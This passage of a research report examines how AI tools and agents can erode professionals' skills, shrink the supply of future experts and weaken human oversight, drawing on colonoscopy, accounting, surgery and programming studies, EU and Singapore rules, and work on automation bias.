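The odds ratio compares the odds of finding a growth after AI use with the odds before it, so 1 means no change. The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A lasting loss as large as the six points in Poland is therefore unlikely, but a loss of three or four points is still possible. The Polish interval runs from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Both studies are consistent with a modest loss.

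However, the Polish result may have a cause other than AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed after this adjustment.

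The detection rate on days with AI adds to this doubt, because at 25.3% it was lower than the doctors had achieved unaided before the software arrived. A randomized trial of the same software had found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so in Poland, doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of these patients without it, close to the 22.4% they found on AI-free days. We would expect this pattern if the later patients had fewer adenomas, but also if the doctors had become worse on both kinds of day, and we can't tell from the data which is true.

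About two thirds of the overall drop came from the five women doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The fourteen men's rate fell by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. Unusually high rates often move back toward the average, so some of the drop might have happened without AI.

Even if AI did cause the decline, lost skill is not the most likely explanation. The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they were hardly out of practice after three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would still harm patients, but a clinic might be able to fix it faster than a loss of skill.

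Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may appear while doctors use AI and fade after they stop. This would reconcile the two studies, but a Japanese study counts against it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. As in Poland, the researchers measured unaided performance while AI was in use elsewhere, and they found no decline. Doctors who had detected many adenomas before the software was introduced improved. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that it covered only one center and that developers of the software were on the research team. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

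The Norwegian trial also has limitations. It counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could not detect whether doctors became worse at spotting smaller ones. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their improvement could mask some deskilling. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors did about 174 each, so their average could hide a brief decline just after they stopped using AI. The estimates in the table also don't adjust for changes in the patients, more of whom had symptoms in the last phase.

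*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classifies the evidence for deskilling as a "signal", a finding that needs further testing. That description is fair, because the Polish study is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance but doesn't show that they lost a skill.

### Accountants who lost their software

A Finnish accounting department provides a clearer case of skills lost through disuse, because its software did nearly the whole task. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied the department, part of an IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees, in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). Its accountants had long used a program that calculated how much value assets such as buildings and cars lose each year. Finnish accounting and tax rules can give different amounts, so the program also tracked the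 differences and filled in the tax forms. The program followed fixed rules and was not AI. In 2015 the firm chose a more general accounting system, which left much of this work to people.

One accountant found that she no longer knew how to do these calculations. The staff also discovered that the old program had been performing a step they had forgotten or had never known was necessary. Managers had left that step out of the new system because they thought it was a luxury feature. Nobody noticed the omission for at least a year, until the numbers in the balance sheet didn't match.

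The loss had stayed hidden because the old program was so reliable. It included explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely read them. They also gave little attention to training on changes in tax law, since the supplier would update the program anyway. This was a sensible use of their time as long as the firm kept the program.

The evidence is vivid but limited. The 2018 study found only three people who had used both systems, and one of them had never learned to do the work by hand. It relied on interviews and didn't test anyone's skills before or after. A fuller 2023 study, based on 25 interviews at the firm and elsewhere, reports that three experienced accountants struggled without the program. News coverage such as Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who had forgotten several routine tasks, which can make the finding sound broader than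 it is.

The accountants recovered by copying the old program's forms into spreadsheets, checking new calculations against past records, and writing manuals for one another. The firm also sent them on courses and paid the old program's supplier for help with the hardest cases. All this took time, and one accountant who had mostly done general accounting now spent most of her time on fixed assets. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial. He thought complacency had caught the team off guard.

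### What this suggests about AI agents

An AI agent is more like the accounting program than the polyp detector. A doctor using a detector still steers the camera and examines the bowel, and so gets some practice each time. A programmer who hands an entire bug fix to an agent may never look at the faulty code. Agents could therefore cause more deskilling than detection software, especially in tasks that people stop doing altogether. Agents can explain their work, which might help people keep up their skills, but the accountants didn't read the explanations they had.

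No study yet seems to have tested experienced professionals' unaided skills before and after months of working with agents. Such a study could ask programmers to find the causes of comparable bugs on their own, once at the start and again a year later, and compare their results with those of similar programmers who had not used agents. It would also need to give participants a good reason to try hard, so that low effort was not mistaken for lost skill.

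Surveys of workers' worries can't establish how much skill they have lost. Lenharo reports that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in a US survey worry about losing skills by relying too much on AI. They may have noticed changes that researchers have not measured, but they may also be reacting to news about the Polish study. The accountants' experience suggests that people can lose a skill without worrying about it, so a low figure would not show that workers had kept their skills.

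### Navigation and the case for letting skills go

Many people who rely on satellite navigation would struggle to cross an unfamiliar city with a paper map, and few of them regret it. People have given up many skills as tools improved, and they spent the time they saved on other things. On one view, deskilling is often just a loss that comes with progress, and keeping every old skill alive would be a waste.

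This is a good argument when the tool is dependable and mistakes do little harm. A driver whose navigation fails can follow road signs, ask someone, or turn around. They will usually notice a wrong route before it does much harm, because the street names don't match or the destination isn't there. The argument is weaker for a mountain rescue team, because a wrong turn can be dangerous and there may be no one to ask.

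van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study that shares its title, make a more careful version of the argument. They describe the change as "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. They compare this with calculators and autopilot, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong.

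A tool can be worth having even if it weakens unaided performance. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic gets that benefit when the software is on, but detection falls by 6 points when it is off. If *s* is the share of examinations with AI, the average change is 8.1*s* − 6(1 − *s*). Detection improves overall if *s* is above about 43%, and the gain is 6.7 points at 90%.

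The true benefit may be smaller. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials exaggerated it, because the doctors in the comparison group had also used AI and may have become less careful without it. Detecting more growths also doesn't necessarily prevent more cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, reports that doctors in that study found more large adenomas and invasive cancers without AI than with it. It suggests that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, the number of detections is the wrong measure to use in the calculation above.

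### When a lost skill still matters

Lost skills matter most obviously when a tool stops working or a company gives it up. How much they matter then depends on how quickly someone has to take over. The accountants had months to relearn their task, and a ticket company can usually wait a few days to fix a one-cent error, but a pilot may have only seconds. Companies can prepare for a failure by keeping a second tool, which may be cheaper than keeping every employee in practice.

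A skill can matter even more when a tool makes a mistake than when it stops working. If the ticket company's agent goes offline, everyone knows a person has to step in, but if it writes a rounding rule that works for ordinary tickets and overcharges groups, nobody will step in unless someone recognizes the fault. In another letter about the Polish colonoscopy study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors may start waiting for the software's markings instead of searching for themselves. They could then miss growths that the software doesn't mark.

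People can sometimes recognize a mistake without having the skill to do the work. A bookkeeper can see that two totals disagree without knowing how the software calculated either. But if both totals come from the same faulty calculation, they will agree and still be wrong. Catching the error then takes enough experience to see that the figure is implausible. The accounting manager in Finland disliked losing the old program, but thought that relearning the work had made his team better at asking whether a number made sense.

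Old skills can also become useful again when conditions change. Suppose a new tax law treats leased cars differently, and the accounting software still applies the old rule. An accountant who understands the calculation can spot the error and work out the correct amount. One who knows only how to use the software has to wait for an update, and may not realize it needs one. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, thinks society should treat some basic skills as non-negotiable, including the ability to verify a calculation. His view fits these cases, because people need to check figures in almost every kind of office work.

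Not everyone in a company needs to keep every skill. The Finnish firm forgot how its program worked but could still manage, partly because the supplier knew and was willing to help. An agent's developer can offer less of such help. It may understand the agent well, but it won't know that the ticket company's accountants rely on an old rounding rule for their monthly reports. If the company's own staff forget this, there may be nobody outside the company who can remind them.

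## Failure to acquire skill: how the supply of future experts can shrink

Never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place, can happen in two ways. If the ticket company hires a graduate as a junior programmer and gives her an agent, she may approve two hundred of its repairs in her first year without learning to find a fault herself. Or the company may leave the small repairs to the agent and hire no juniors, so the graduate never gets the job in which she would have learned. US payroll records show that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen mainly because employers hire fewer of them, so some may already be losing the chance to learn on the job.

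Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling. A researcher can compare an experienced programmer's unaided work with what the same person could do a year earlier, but a beginner has no earlier skill level for comparison. The only useful comparison is with beginners who learned without an agent, and there may soon be few of them.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes how AI might keep trainee doctors from acquiring diagnostic skill. Doctors recognize a disease partly through an "illness script", a mental outline of how it usually appears and what sets it apart from similar conditions. They build the script by comparing possible diagnoses themselves. If AI does the comparing, a trainee may treat the patient correctly without forming the script. Greengrass expects the risk to be greatest in ambiguous cases, because AI helps doctors most in those cases.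 A trainee could also learn something false from a faulty output, which Greengrass calls mis-skilling. Researchers have yet to test these hypotheses.

### How routine work trained surgeons

In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant, so trainees can practice without the hospital having to set aside time for it. These trainees, known in US hospitals as residents, begin with simple tasks such as holding tissue out of the way, and take on harder parts of the operation as they improve.

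Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, looked at what happened when hospitals introduced surgical robots, which a surgeon steers from a console. *Shadow Learning* (2018) combines two years of observation at five sites with interviews at 13 teaching hospitals. The usual way of training worked well in open surgery but poorly in robotic surgery, where residents did much less of the work. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that these residents got "ten to twenty times less practice".

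The practice residents did get was also worse. An article about the research, published on the medical website KevinMD (2018), describes surgeons who constantly corrected residents and took back the controls when the residents struggled. A resident who loses the robot's controls can only watch, whereas one who loses the lead in open surgery can still help. Very few residents learned robotic surgery well, yet all of them could legally perform it once they finished their training.

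The few trainees who succeeded did so partly by bending the rules. They specialized in robotics earlier than they were supposed to, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and looked for operations they could struggle through with little supervision. Beane calls this "shadow learning". It produced some skilled surgeons, but a hospital can't rely on it to train a whole cohort.

The study did not follow the residents to see how their patients fared. These robots were not AI, but the mechanism doesn't depend on AI. In an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Beane argues that companies often block the same kind of learning when they introduce intelligent machines. At the ticket company, a senior programmer used to pass small faults to a junior because she had no time for them. Explaining the work took patience, but she got help in return. Now she can pass them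 to an agent, and she has no practical reason to involve the junior.

### What programmers learn when a chatbot helps

Several experiments have tested how much people learn while they work with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot that saw their code and could write the full solution. All of them had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read and find errors in code that used it.

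The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

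Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How people used the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
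| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Half of these people scored about as well as the group without AI, and the other half did much worse. But the groups were very small, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked for explanations may have already been more curious, and might have scored well with any tool.

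The participants were new to Trio but not to programming. More than half had at least seven years of programming experience, although Anthropic calls the sample "mostly junior". People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the problem is not confined to novices. However, the study can't show whether someone learning to program for the first time would lose more or less. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and some people in the AI group might have caught up the next time they used Trio.

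### What changes with an agent

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, because asking a chatbot a question requires thought. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared the two by asking 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a deliberately limited chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short, generic examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

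Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. One of them said, "I didn't have to think at all." These students then did much worse on twelve questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which researchers usually call a large effect.

In a final task, all the students had twenty minutes to add three features to their game with only the limited chatbot to help. The group that had used the agent did about as well as the other group, but had started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. The agent's good code probably made up for the students' poor understanding of it, but it would no longer do so once the code had a fault that nobody knew about.

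The agent also hid differences in ability. With the limited chatbot, students who knew more about web programming produced more accurate code. With the agent, nearly everyone's code was accurate, although the stronger students still understood theirs better. A manager who judges juniors by the code they submit could therefore miss never-skilling.

Every student had some AI help, so the experiment did not compare using an agent with working alone. The chatbot in the experiment also wrote less of the code than an ordinary chatbot would have, so the gap between agents and chatbots at work is probably smaller than the experiment found.

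### Remembering code and finding errors in it

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), 55 students, most with little programming experience, solved three introductory problems using either ChatGPT or a web search without AI features. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems and the search group 69%. When asked about the work immediately afterward, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT group had taken in less initially.

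After two days, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the search group. But people remember text they wrote better than text they pasted, and someone can forget a line and still have learned to program. The ChatGPT group also spent about 16 minutes on the problems, while the search group spent 24. The ChatGPT group might have learned as much if they had spent the other eight minutes studying the solutions.

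In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) used a test closer to what a supervisor has to do. Their 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot. For a third program, they read only the description. The researchers then planted errors in each participant's two programs and in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participant to find them.

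| Code | Share of errors found | Average time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

This is stronger evidence than the sample size suggests, because each person was compared with themselves. Participants also did better with code they had prompted for and checked than with unfamiliar code, which shows that people learn something about code by prompting for it and checking it. The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming, and searching for errors took only half a minute longer. For a program this short, the missed errors matter more than the lost time. Participants who copied the task description into the chatbot and kept most of what it wrote were the slowest to find errors.

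Other studies have found smaller effects or none. Bergh and Vassar cite an early experiment in which an AI tool helped beginners write better Python code but made no significant difference to what they remembered, immediately or a week later. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI.

The experiments are fairly good evidence that people who let AI do a task understand that work less well, but much weaker evidence that they become less capable programmers. Most participants were students, every test came within a week of the work, and nobody has followed beginners for the several years it takes to become an expert. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning but only on a small scale, while AI companies have vast usage records that don't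 show what users can do without AI.

### When people kept what they had learned

The best evidence that AI does not generally harm skill acquisition comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 support staff at a software company that introduced an AI tool in stages. The tool suggested replies during customer chats, based on how the company's best staff handled similar problems. Staff with the tool resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and newer workers gained most.

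During outages of the tool, staff who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The gain was larger for those who had used it longer, as we would expect if they were learning from its suggestions. The study observed workers doing their own jobs for months, so its result deserves at least as much weight as that of a one-hour experiment.

The design of an AI tool can affect whether it harms learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students either no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or a tutor built on the same model, for practice in mathematics. Teachers had supplied the tutor with hints and common mistakes, and it was meant to guide students without giving them the answer. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but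 17% lower in a later exam taken without help. Students with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice, but about the same as those without AI in the exam.

These results fit the programming experiments if learning depends on whether beginners do the work they need to learn. The tutor left students to solve the problem, and the programmers who asked only about concepts still had to write the code and fix their errors. Students who got answers from the ordinary chatbot and programmers who pasted in finished code skipped that work.

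The support staff are harder to explain, since the tool wrote replies for them. But they had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it, and the customer's response soon showed whether it had worked. The same kinds of problem also recurred. A support worker who has seen a good answer to a billing question twenty times will probably remember it, whereas a junior programmer may get a hundred lines of code from an agent to fix a fault she will never see again. The outage test also measured speed at familiar work, which people can learn by imitation, while the programming quizzes tested understanding of something new.

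Agents usually do the whole task, so by default they are more like the ordinary chatbot than the tutor. A junior employee can still ask an agent to explain its work, or find the fault herself before letting the agent write the repair. Both take extra time, and she has little reason to do either if her employer judges her by how many repairs she finishes.

Some beginners may learn different skills sooner. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior developers, one of whom described AI as "a tutor that's there for you". Twelve of them no longer asked senior colleagues how to write a piece of code. They still asked about business rules, the project's conventions and the overall design, which are arguably better uses of an expert's time. But most of the developers also thought they were learning less deeply. Developers may be able to acquire good judgment about software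 design without years of fixing small faults, but no study has yet tested this.

### How a smaller intake reduces the number of experts

A simple model shows why a profession might notice the problem late. Suppose it has 1,000 experts, and 4% retire or leave each year. Every year 80 juniors enter, and half become experts after five years. The profession gains and loses 40 experts a year, so the total stays the same.

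Employers then halve the number of juniors they take on to 40 a year. The number of experts stays the same for five years, because the people who qualify in that time had already started training. After that, only 20 qualify each year. The number of experts *n* years after the five-year period ends is 500 + 500 × 0.96^*n*, which gives about 832 after ten years. It would eventually settle at 500, where the annual loss of 4% equals the 20 people who qualify.

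The number of juniors is only half of the calculation. The table varies the share of them who become experts.

| Juniors hired per year | Share who become experts | Experts after 5 years | Experts after 15 years | Eventual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | One half | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40 | One half | 1,000 | 832 | 500 |
| 80 | One quarter | 1,000 | 832 | 500 |
| 40 | One quarter | 1,000 | 749 | 250 |
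| 40 | Three quarters | 1,000 | 916 | 750 |

If a profession hires as many juniors as before but successfully trains only half as many, it ends up with the same shortage of experts as if it had halved its hiring. This shortage would be harder to spot because the hiring figures would look normal. Better training can make up for some of the missing juniors, as the last row shows.

Recovery is slow as well. Suppose employers see in year ten that they have only 908 experts and go back to hiring 80 juniors. The number of experts still falls to 832 by year fifteen, because the smaller groups are already in training. Making up half the shortfall then takes another 17 years, unless employers hire more juniors than they used to.

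Halving the intake is an assumption, and recent changes look milder. An 11% fall in intake, roughly the fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed US occupations, would still leave about 963 experts after fifteen years. However, that employment figure includes young people who already had jobs, so hiring may have fallen further.

The profession may also need fewer experts. If agents reduced the number needed to 800, the halved intake would cause no shortage until about year 18. If companies used agents to produce much more work that experts had to check, a shortage could come sooner. Companies could also persuade older staff to stay, recruit from abroad or retrain people from related occupations. The model leaves out all of these possibilities. It also leaves out pay, which would rise as experts became scarce and attract more beginners, though they would need at least five years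 before they could fill an expert's job.

Individual companies have little reason to prevent the shortage. An employer that trains a junior for five years pays for her mistakes and her teachers' time, and then a competitor can offer her a higher salary. An employer that hires no juniors saves money immediately and can hope to recruit experts trained elsewhere, but this works only as long as enough companies keep training people.

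### Mentors who spend their time checking

Training also depends on experts who are willing to teach. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software for a few months. Experienced contributors mentor them, and some newcomers later return as mentors. Xing, Feng and colleagues read the mentors' mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators for *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026).

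Mentors used to judge newcomers' understanding by the work they submitted, but AI has made that much less reliable. One mentor accepted an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the applicant could not use basic programming tools. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an answer written by AI. One newcomer told a mentor that they could not submit any more work until their AI usage limit reset.

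Mentors responded by interviewing applicants on video, reviewing code on the assumption that nobody had read it, and enforcing their project's rules on AI. Several said this left them less time and energy for teaching. One organization withdrew from the program because it could no longer cope. In the model's terms, AI can reduce the share of newcomers who become experts, and when mentors leave as a result, the next group has fewer people to learn from.

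The interviews also revealed some benefits. Mentors used AI to prepare introductory material, summarize contributions and give newcomers quicker feedback. Some found that asking a newcomer to explain the code let them check the newcomer's understanding and teach at the same time.

Xing and colleagues did not interview any newcomers, so their findings about learning are the mentors' impressions. People with complaints may also be more likely to write to a mailing list. Google runs the program and employs three of the researchers, but that would give them little reason to exaggerate its problems. The study is good evidence that mentors' work has changed, though it can't show how many fewer newcomers will become experts.

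Enrollment in US computing degrees has also been falling, so companies that decide to hire junior workers again may find fewer qualified applicants.

### Knowledge that leaves with experienced staff

Part of what an expert knows applies only to one organization. The ticket company's senior programmer, for example, knows why the accountants still need the old rounding rule. If she retires, the company loses that knowledge even if it hires an equally good programmer from elsewhere. Juniors used to prevent this loss without anyone planning it, because they worked beside her for years and asked why things were done a certain way.

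The US nuclear weapons program suffered such a loss with a material code-named Fogbank, which it stopped making around 1989 and later needed again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that few records of the process remained and that almost all of the staff who understood it had retired or left. Engineers had to work out the process again. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they eventually discovered that the material depended on an impurity that the modern process removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even careful notes would not have mentioned it.

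Agents may reduce some of these losses. An agent can search twenty years of emails for the reason behind a rule, which no new employee has time to do, and it can record why it made each change. But it can only find what somebody wrote down. The rounding rule is an unwritten habit that two departments share, so the agent would probably learn of it only after a repair had disrupted the monthly reports.

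A company can also ask experts to explain their work before they leave, which works best when the listener knows enough to ask good questions. A junior who has spent three years fixing refund faults might ask why the program rounds so early, and the question would remind the senior programmer of the accountants. Someone who has only approved an agent's repairs is less likely to ask. If the company stopped hiring juniors, there may be no one to take over the work.

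## Oversight capacity: what a supervisor needs and how agents weaken it

A company can keep all its experts and still fail to supervise its agents, because expertise, or knowledge of the work, is only one of five parts of oversight capacity. Supervisors also need attention, time, the authority to step in, and situation awareness, which means understanding what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next.

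### Five ways to miss the same mistake

Suppose a storm cancels dozens of trains, and the ticket company has an agent refund the passengers. The agent draws up a list of 4,000 payments and asks a supervisor to approve it. About 300 people on the list have already exchanged their tickets for another day, so the company owes them nothing. The agent missed this because it worked from the table of canceled trains, and the company records exchanges elsewhere. Once the money is sent, it will be hard to get back.

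| What the supervisor lacks | How the mistake gets through |
|---|---|
| Expertise | She doesn't know that an exchange cancels the right to a refund, so the list looks fine to her. |
| Situation awareness | She knows the rule but not which records the agent used, and assumes it checked for exchanges. |
| Attention | This is her sixtieth approval prompt of the day, and she reads only the first line. |
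| Time | She suspects a problem, but checking would take an hour and her manager wants an answer in five minutes. |
| Authority | She finds the mistake, but only the head of customer service can hold up refunds, and he has gone home. |

Having plenty of one part rarely makes up for missing another. If each part were in place 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be in place only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The real figure would probably be somewhat higher because lapses tend to coincide, as when a rushed supervisor is also inattentive.

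Situation awareness is the least familiar of the five. The engineer Mica Endsley, who developed the idea for pilots, divides it into noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. The supervisor might notice that the list has 4,000 names and correctly predict that the money will leave as soon as she clicks, but she would still miss the mistake if she didn't understand where the names came from.

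### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers some of these parts. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, such as employers that use them. Its main oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, promoting and dismissing people. An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but the refund agent probably would not.

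| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Measures to support their staff's understanding of AI | February 2, 2025 (amended July 27, 2026) |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that people can oversee effectively | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Same dates as Article 14 |

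The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay covers the whole part of the Act that regulates high-risk systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Employers therefore don't yet have to meet the Act's requirements for human overseers, even when they use AI to choose whom to hire.

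The same amendment weakened Article 4, the only one of the three already in force. Employers previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that they must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. National market surveillance authorities enforce the article, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

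Article 14, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is more specific. It requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. These provisions correspond to expertise, situation awareness and authority. The article deals with attention mainly by requiring that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. It doesn't mention time, although an employer could hardly give overseers the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires without giving them enough time.

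Knowing about a bias may not be enough to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act places the awareness duty on providers, while automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. They question whether the law should regulate the bias itself rather than only require awareness of it. A provider could warn the refund supervisor about automation bias on every screen, but it cannot control how many prompts her employer gives her.

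### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore has voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the first version in January 2026 and updated it on May 20, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Both versions recommend human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, which would cover the refund list. The first version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), also warns that workers may lose basic knowledge of their trade as agents take over more of the work, and accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes "impractical at scale".

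The update, also called *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, pays more attention to whether oversight works. It advises organizations to check that overseers have the expertise to judge an agent's actions, and gives the example of people who use agents to write software they couldn't review themselves. It also recommends tracking how often overseers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean overseers are approving requests without reading them.

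However, the rejection rate is hard to interpret. If 2% of an agent's requests are wrong, a perfect supervisor rejects 2% of them and a careless one might reject none. But about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), a batch of 100 requests would contain no errors, and the perfect supervisor would reject none either. An employer therefore needs a long record, or an independent way to find the agent's mistakes, to tell the two supervisors apart.

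### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like these expect oversight that people mostly can't provide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep the power to overrule an algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from earlier research that people often accept an algorithm's bad advice, reject its good advice, and have trouble judging its accuracy.

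Green's second criticism is that the rules can make things worse. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green wants the burden of proof reversed, so that an agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that people can actually oversee it, before using it.

The research Green reviewed mostly concerned systems that give an official a score or a recommendation, such as a score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. An agent's long series of actions is probably harder to judge than a single score, so the criticism should apply at least as strongly to agents. But the criticism doesn't show that human oversight is useless. A supervisor who catches half of an agent's serious mistakes is well worth having, as long as the company doesn't plan as if she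 will catch them all.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, explains why well-intentioned automation can produce poor oversight. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial control rooms, where computers had taken over much of the work of adjusting temperatures, flows and pressures. Bainbridge argues that designers see human operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the tasks that were too difficult to automate, and also has two new jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

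An operator who takes over needs skills that fade without use and up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cited earlier research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. A plant can install an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. And if the plant bought a computer because it makes decisions faster or better than people do, they can't check every decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

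Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also saw that the first people to supervise these systems had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Companies that use agents today are in a similar position, since most of their senior programmers learned to program without them.

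Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on existing research, and it fits some agents better than others. The refund agent can wait for an answer, while a chemical reaction continues as the operator thinks. But an agent's work is harder to check than a plant's temperature, which the operator knows should be roughly at a certain level. A list of payments or a thousand lines of new code may have no obvious normal value to compare it with.

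### Automation bias in the cockpit and the clinic

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had students carry out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that alerted them to events that needed their attention. The aid was usually right, but it failed to report a few events and gave wrong instructions about others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for students without it. They followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although the other instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

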